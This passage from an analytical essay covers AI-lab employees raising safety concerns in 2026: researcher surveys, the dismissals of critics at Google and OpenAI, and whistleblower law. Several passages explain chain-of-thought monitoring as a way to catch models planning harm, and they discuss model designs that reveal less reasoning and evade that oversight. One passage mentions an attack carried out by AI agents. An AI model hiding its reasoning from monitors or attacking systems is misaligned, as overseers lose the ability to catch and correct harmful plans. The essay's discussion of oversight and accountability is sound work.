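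The AI Impacts question may instead have exaggerated concern, because someone who has never thought about extinction but has to give a probability may write down a small number such as 5% to be safe. Scientific American also argues that the framing exaggerates concern. O'Donovan and colleagues also object that the survey treated researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future.

Field's results are more informative about how engineers might regard a cautious colleague. Since 77% think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 43% think people overstate the risk, at least a fifth must believe both. An engineer in that group might dismiss talk of extinction and still want the model tested properly. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Industry respondents rejected that statement slightly more firmly than safety researchers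 did, averaging 1.86 against 2.14 on a five-point scale, but with only 18 people from industry and about ten safety researchers, the difference means little.

Field also asked when people should build AI that is better than the best human scientists. Of those who answered, 51% said soon or as fast as possible and 49% said later or never.

The Cybernews figures for slowing and pausing add up to 54.9%. This is evidently the result that *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November as more than half favouring slowing or stopping frontier development. With about 100 respondents, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 45% to 65%, even if Cybernews had chosen them at random. Asked for the greatest danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose misuse by people and only 20.4% chose AI pursuing aims its designers didn't intend.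 A safety researcher who fears losing control of AI may therefore find that many colleagues who support a slowdown are worried about misuse, such as cyberattacks, instead.

None of these surveys is mainly about staff at frontier companies. In the UCL survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and only about 5% of the people invited completed it. Respondents who worked for firms were more likely than the rest to think the public worries too much about AI's risks, which might suggest company staff are less concerned than academics.

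A survey dominated by academics may underestimate how seriously staff at frontier companies take the danger of automating AI research. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe risks, but the academics were more sceptical than those at companies that it would lead to explosive growth.

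The published results of the UCL and Field surveys also cover only researchers' own views. To detect pluralistic ignorance, a company would have to ask its staff anonymously whether they favour slower development and what share of their colleagues they think do. If 55% favoured it and the average guess was 25%, many staff would be underestimating support among their colleagues. If the average guess was also about 55%, people who kept quiet would have some other reason for doing so.

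### Whether the Hugging Face hack changed people's minds

People may also have spoken up in 2026 because they had become more worried. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development because of the Hugging Face hack, which it disclosed in July. Nine people told the reporters quoted by The Irish Times that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met afterwards to discuss what to do, and that many agreed companies were building AI too fast. Coxon said the hack had increased his fears.

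thezvi, who had worried about AI for years, also changed his position. Before the hack he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, because he thought it was too early and the available tools were bad. Afterwards he wrote that OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix severe problems with how its models behaved. If someone that familiar with the arguments could move, so could an engineer who had previously thought them far-fetched. Roy Bahat, who runs the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, said that sober researchers who had prided themselves on being even-handed were "now sounding terrified".

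Some employees held the concern long before July. The 20 researchers who named automated AI research as a severe risk did so almost a year before the hack, and in June Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause potentially dangerous AI work. The petition's organisers published it only days after OpenAI disclosed the hack, but its text is about automated AI research and doesn't mention the hack.

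Others had changed their minds gradually as the technology improved. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, wrote in his comment on the petition that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock" even after three years of testing what AI could do. His colleague Stephanie Chan wrote that progress had surprised her every few months, however often she updated her predictions. Neither described hiding an opinion they had already settled on.

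The public statements in September are harder to attribute to the hack alone. Anyone it had convinced in July had about seven weeks to say so before Coxon resigned, yet several people posted within days of his resignation. That timing fits well with Granovetter's model, in which one person's action prompts others who are already close to their thresholds. But journalists were also looking for AI employees with something to say that week, and some researchers may have posted because they thought people would finally listen.

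The hack could have encouraged people to speak without making them more worried. An engineer who feared looking incompetent could now point to a real attack by agents, which is easier to defend than a theory about future machines. Someone who did become more worried would have seen more danger in keeping quiet, and so would have needed fewer allies before speaking.

Anonymous surveys of the same employees before and after July could have separated these explanations. If the share who privately wanted slower development had stayed the same while more people said so publicly, the hack and Coxon's resignation would mostly have revealed existing opinions. A rise in the private share would have shown that some people had changed their minds. The 40% in 2024 who opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and the 55% in October 2026 who wanted to slow or pause it aren't directly comparable, because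 the two surveys used different questions and sampled different people.

Even after employees learn how many of their colleagues share the concern, they can come to misjudge it again. A company where many employees have just spoken up may go quiet if some of them leave or if others see a critic penalised, and new recruits would then hear no one raise the concern. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn may have silenced staff who took it as a warning, even if most of them were as worried as before.

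## Whether staff are dismissed for raising concerns or for breaking rules

Since 2020, Google and OpenAI have parted with at least seven people who had recently criticised their employer or objected to its plans. Most believe they lost their jobs because of the criticism, while the companies give other reasons, usually that the person broke a rule. Both explanations can be true of the same dismissal. A company may find a real breach because it went looking for one, or dismiss a critic for something it would have overlooked in anyone else.

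### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Gebru and Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied harms such as biased output. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She said she would comply only if Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had objected to the paper, and that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation and ended her employment immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant studies and that she had submitted it too late for a proper review.

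Mitchell then searched her work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about inequality at Google and about Gebru's dismissal. Both explanations could be true, since she might have broken a rule while collecting evidence for a complaint.

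### Two earlier cases at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote a memo warning that foreign spies could steal the company's models and research secrets. After a major security incident, he sent it to the board, and HR formally warned him for doing so. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for leaking information. By his account, which thezvi summarises, the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. He says OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, although the team had already made that timetable public.

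Aschenbrenner also says OpenAI told him that the memo was why he was getting "a firing and not a warning". If he remembers this correctly, he was punished more harshly because of the memo, even if he had also broken a rule. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. He does not deny sharing the document, but he and OpenAI disagree about whether doing so was normal there. He says several dozen former colleagues confirmed that such conversations were normal.

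In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. KFGO reported that the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Sayidali and colleagues note that OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objections, which included concerns about child safety, and that it denied any connection. The timing is suspicious, but the public has almost no other evidence about why OpenAI dismissed her. Evidence about the alleged discrimination would normally be in confidential personnel files, and the male colleague may not want it published either.

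### What Wang, Korbak and Balesni were working on

Much more is known about OpenAI's dismissal of Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni in the autumn of 2026. All three had worked on preserving people's ability to monitor how AI models reason. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people who read these steps can sometimes catch a model planning something harmful. In 2025, before either had joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging companies to preserve this ability. Wang was a co-author.

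Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that in the summer of 2026 staff at several companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

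Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had let in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR might not get enough access. METR contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the records, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

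Wang helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which the July petition used. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, she wrote on X that it was "hard to overstate how dangerous speeding towards RSI is", The Straits Times reported. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps making itself more capable. Balesni's estimate of the risk of extinction and Korbak's post about being free to criticise OpenAI appeared in the same week.

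### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak. Its security team questioned several people and asked three of them, Wang, Korbak and Balesni, to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that Greenblatt was responsible for the leak and wanted to read what the three had written to him on Signal. They found that some of the researchers had set those messages to delete automatically.

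A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them. The company gave each a different explanation and, by their account, put none of it in writing. Korbak says it told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details of what he had said or when. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." A security guard took his badge and walked him out. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. Wang says the company told her she had opened an executive's email.

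When the news broke on 1 October, OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

The two sides agree on some of the facts. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, and he used Signal to talk to Greenblatt. Wang could read an executive's email and opened at least one sensitive message. The two sides disagree about whether any of the three passed on confidential information, and whether what they admit doing was against the rules.

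### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source for The Information's article and said they didn't know who was. They argued that they had no motive to leak, because the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to designs that people can't monitor. They also denied telling the press about their own dismissals.

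The letter's account of working norms is central to their defence. They wrote that OpenAI had encouraged them to draw on outside experts, and that the company was writing its internal policies as it went along because nobody had handled an investigation like the one into the Hugging Face hack before. They said that Korbak had made "every effort" to follow the policies in place at the time, and that Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. They complained that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get someone suddenly dismissed, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is".

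According to Wang, she had permission to access the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she could not remove it herself, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. Her phone displayed her inbox and the executive's together without showing which one a message belonged to, and in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

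The letter made three recommendations. It asked OpenAI not to use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, an outside auditor, and to set out clearly how its researchers may work with outside groups. It also said that neither OpenAI nor its rivals should adopt designs that make models even harder to monitor.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They agreed that the industry should preserve monitoring and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors. They said they had championed the three researchers' voices and were "deeply sad" about the outcome, but that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", according to Financial Express. They did not describe the breach, because OpenAI generally keeps employment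 matters private. They also promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, which suggests they did not consider all of the researchers' conduct to be such mistakes.

The undisclosed breach may be connected with a rumour, mentioned in the letter, that somebody shared a memo written for the board. The three wrote that OpenAI had never raised this with them, so they had had no chance to answer it. On 23 October an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox as such.

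### How colleagues reacted

Former colleagues mostly sided with the researchers in public. Pamela Mishkin, who had just founded the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, called the dismissals "a clear effort to undermine" companies' promises about outside evaluators. Girish Sastry, another former employee, wrote that OpenAI gives vague explanations and expects people to forget. Both were judging the company by its record and had not seen the evidence.

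Current OpenAI employees said almost nothing in public, and thezvi, who collected these reactions, noted that nobody there had offered comment. In September, by contrast, several of them were posting under their own names. They may have been afraid, lawyers may have told them not to discuss the case, or they may have known something that made them side with the company. Forlini reported that staff were debating the dismissals inside the company, and Wang said she had heard that people there were spreading vague rumours to discredit her and the others.

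On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the representatives asked what information the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or spoke to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November.

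### Telling a pretext from a real reason

A pretext is a false reason that an employer gives to hide the real one. To detect it, courts and investigators commonly look at the timing of the dismissal, how the employer treated other people who broke the same rule, how clear the rule was, and whether the employer's explanation changed.

OpenAI dismissed the three about three weeks after their posts in September, and about a month after METR published a report that embarrassed the company. That timing fits retaliation, but it also fits a leak inquiry begun after The Information's article of 1 September, which appeared before any of the posts. The date OpenAI first suspected the three would help distinguish these explanations. If investigators had their names before 10 September, the posts can't have been the cause, though Korbak's arguments over METR's access still could have been. OpenAI also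 knew Balesni's and Korbak's published views on monitoring when it hired them, though it may have become less tolerant of criticism over the summer.

According to the open letter, 394 OpenAI employees, including Pachocki, signed the July petition, so asking for a way to slow AI development was evidently not enough to get someone dismissed. That is evidence against the crudest version of the retaliation theory. A better comparison is with people who did what the three did but were less troublesome. OpenAI's security team questioned others during the leak inquiry. If some of them had also used disappearing messages with outsiders and received only a warning, that would be strong evidence of a double standard. Korbak says people throughout Silicon Valley treat such messages as basic good practice. OpenAI has not said how many of its staff use them, or whether it has dismissed anyone else for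 doing so.

The three researchers' jobs make this comparison harder. Someone who works closely with outside safety groups is more likely to criticise the company, and also more likely to be suspected when information seems to have reached such a group. Even a fair inquiry into such a leak would therefore involve questioning many of the company's critics, so the dismissal of three critics is weaker evidence of retaliation than it would be if OpenAI had been investigating, say, false expense claims.

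The rules seem to have been unclear in at least some respects. OpenAI says its policies on sensitive information were clear, but it has not published them, and the researchers say it was still writing the ones that governed the METR investigation. Balesni could have had permission to speak to Greenblatt and still have broken a rule by doing so on Signal. Anthropic was more precise in October, when it told staff to share information with METR's embedded researchers except in listed categories, such as the design of its models. Under a rule like that, the researchers and OpenAI would be arguing about what happened rather than what was allowed.

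OpenAI's public explanation stayed fairly consistent. It alleged mishandled information from the start and a pattern of misconduct by 1 October, so it did not invent the wider accusation in response to the letter. KJZZ also reports that the company accused each of the three of violating its policies more than once. This is harder to reconcile with what Korbak says OpenAI told him in private, which was that he was losing his job over METR. When Forlini asked, the company did not link the dismissals to METR. Its public explanation may also have stayed consistent because it was too vague to contradict.

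The most important question is whether the researchers gave Greenblatt any secrets, and it probably can't be fully answered because their Signal messages have disappeared. Without those messages, neither the researchers nor OpenAI can easily prove their case. Greenblatt says he never shares confidential information with reporters. A company might reasonably lose trust in someone who deleted conversations about its most sensitive work, even if those conversations were harmless. But the researchers could just as reasonably say that they were protecting the conversations from hackers.

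Balesni has suggested that the firings could have been a mistake. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as saying that part of him wished it had been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". If managers honestly but wrongly believed that the three had leaked, the firings would have been unjust but not retaliatory.

OpenAI could settle much of this without publishing anything. It could give an independent investigator its policies as of August, the date it first suspected each researcher, a list of everyone it questioned and what happened to them, and records of which messages Wang opened in the executive's inbox. OpenAI accuses her of opening his email repeatedly, but she admits to only one recent mistake, so the inbox records alone might show who is right.

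### What the law protects

Under at-will employment, an American employee who proves that her employer lied about why it fired her may still lose her case. She also has to show that the real reason was unlawful, usually that she was fired for making a kind of report that the law protects.

Sayidali and colleagues explain that the United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal protections cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most state laws protect only people who report illegal conduct. These laws usually don't protect a tester who thinks a lawful launch is reckless.

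California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes somewhat further. It protects certain employees of frontier developers who have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority to investigate. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final version covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, which leaves out a product engineer who notices a danger.

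The rules of proof in SB 53 favour the employee, who has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, even if it was not the only cause. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate reason. The remark Aschenbrenner says he heard, that he was fired rather than warned because of the memo, would be valuable evidence under such a law, but OpenAI dismissed him long before it took effect.

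Wang, Korbak and Balesni worked on safety and would probably qualify as protected employees. Their internal warnings about models that people can't monitor might count as protected reports if a court accepted that the danger was specific and catastrophic. Their conversations with METR or Greenblatt almost certainly would not count, because SB 53 does not list outside nonprofits among those an employee may report to. The law would therefore not stop OpenAI from dismissing a researcher for speaking to a safety group, even if she was trying to prevent a disaster.

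Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would set a lower threshold for protection. It would protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken a law and the danger was not catastrophic. An employee would only need to reasonably believe that the danger existed, and the company could not force her into private arbitration. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that the bill would also cover former employees and independent contractors and give people six years to bring a claim.

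Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In late September 2026, he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block, and in early November it was still pending. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If the whistleblower bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and that several of their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. That may help the bill, which has sponsors in both parties, although Grassley, a Republican, will no longer chair the Senate's judiciary committee.

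The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive puts more of the burden of proof on the employer. If an employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the employer retaliated, and the employer has to prove that it had other, justified grounds. Since August 2026 the directive has also applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. But it protects only people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and it allows them to go public only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. It would help an engineer in Dublin or Paris, but DeepMind's staff in London have to rely on British law because Britain has left the EU.

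### Why a justified dismissal can still silence people

Even if the three researchers did something for which any company would dismiss people, a secret reason can have a wider chilling effect than a harsh but public one. If their colleagues knew the reason, they could avoid doing the same thing and otherwise carry on as before. Since they don't, they can't tell which of their own habits might get them dismissed. A cautious tester might stop using Signal, turn down calls from METR and drop her objection to the next launch, though OpenAI may mind only her use of Signal.

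Mark Granovetter's threshold example can be applied to speaking up. Each of 100 people will speak once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99, so everyone eventually speaks. If a dismissal makes each person slightly more timid, raising every threshold by one, nobody will speak first and all 100 stay silent. A company could therefore lose most of its open criticism without intending to, and its managers might conclude that staff were now content.

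There is little direct evidence that this happened at OpenAI. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had told him they were "afraid to talk to third parties now" and afraid to raise safety concerns. He is well placed to hear from them, but his account is secondhand and he has a stake in the matter. Engadget reported that Wang warned staff they could be next if they "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups". Her warning may itself have frightened people. Anyone who publicises a dismissal they believe was unjust puts pressure on the company, but also tells colleagues that speaking up is dangerous.

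Dismissals don't always silence people. More than a thousand Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru after she lost her job. Gebru and her managers had both described their dispute, so employees could support her without wondering whether she had done something much worse. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, would have been vouching for colleagues accused of a breach that the company refused to describe.

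OpenAI has legitimate reasons not to give details of the breach, which might reveal the secrets it was protecting, harm the researchers' reputations or lead to a lawsuit. It could still have explained the rules for working with outside organisations, as the letter asked, without giving details about any individual. thezvi considered clear rules an early test of the company's intentions.

The dismissals did not end OpenAI's work with METR, though Balesni had feared they would. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but thought the terms fell short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

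One of those terms could make any fear among staff more harmful. Apollo may talk to OpenAI's researchers, but it can't publish information based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule keeps Apollo from publishing gossip as a finding. But an employee who tells Apollo about a problem must expect that Apollo may ask OpenAI to confirm it, and on a small team her managers could probably guess who reported it. Wang had already said she was worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

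Some staff kept talking, including the employees who spoke anonymously to Axios for its November report on unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, people at the same companies had been saying under their own names that AI might kill everyone. The Axios sources may have stayed anonymous because the dismissals frightened them, but they were also describing confidential models, which few people would have done openly even before the dismissals.
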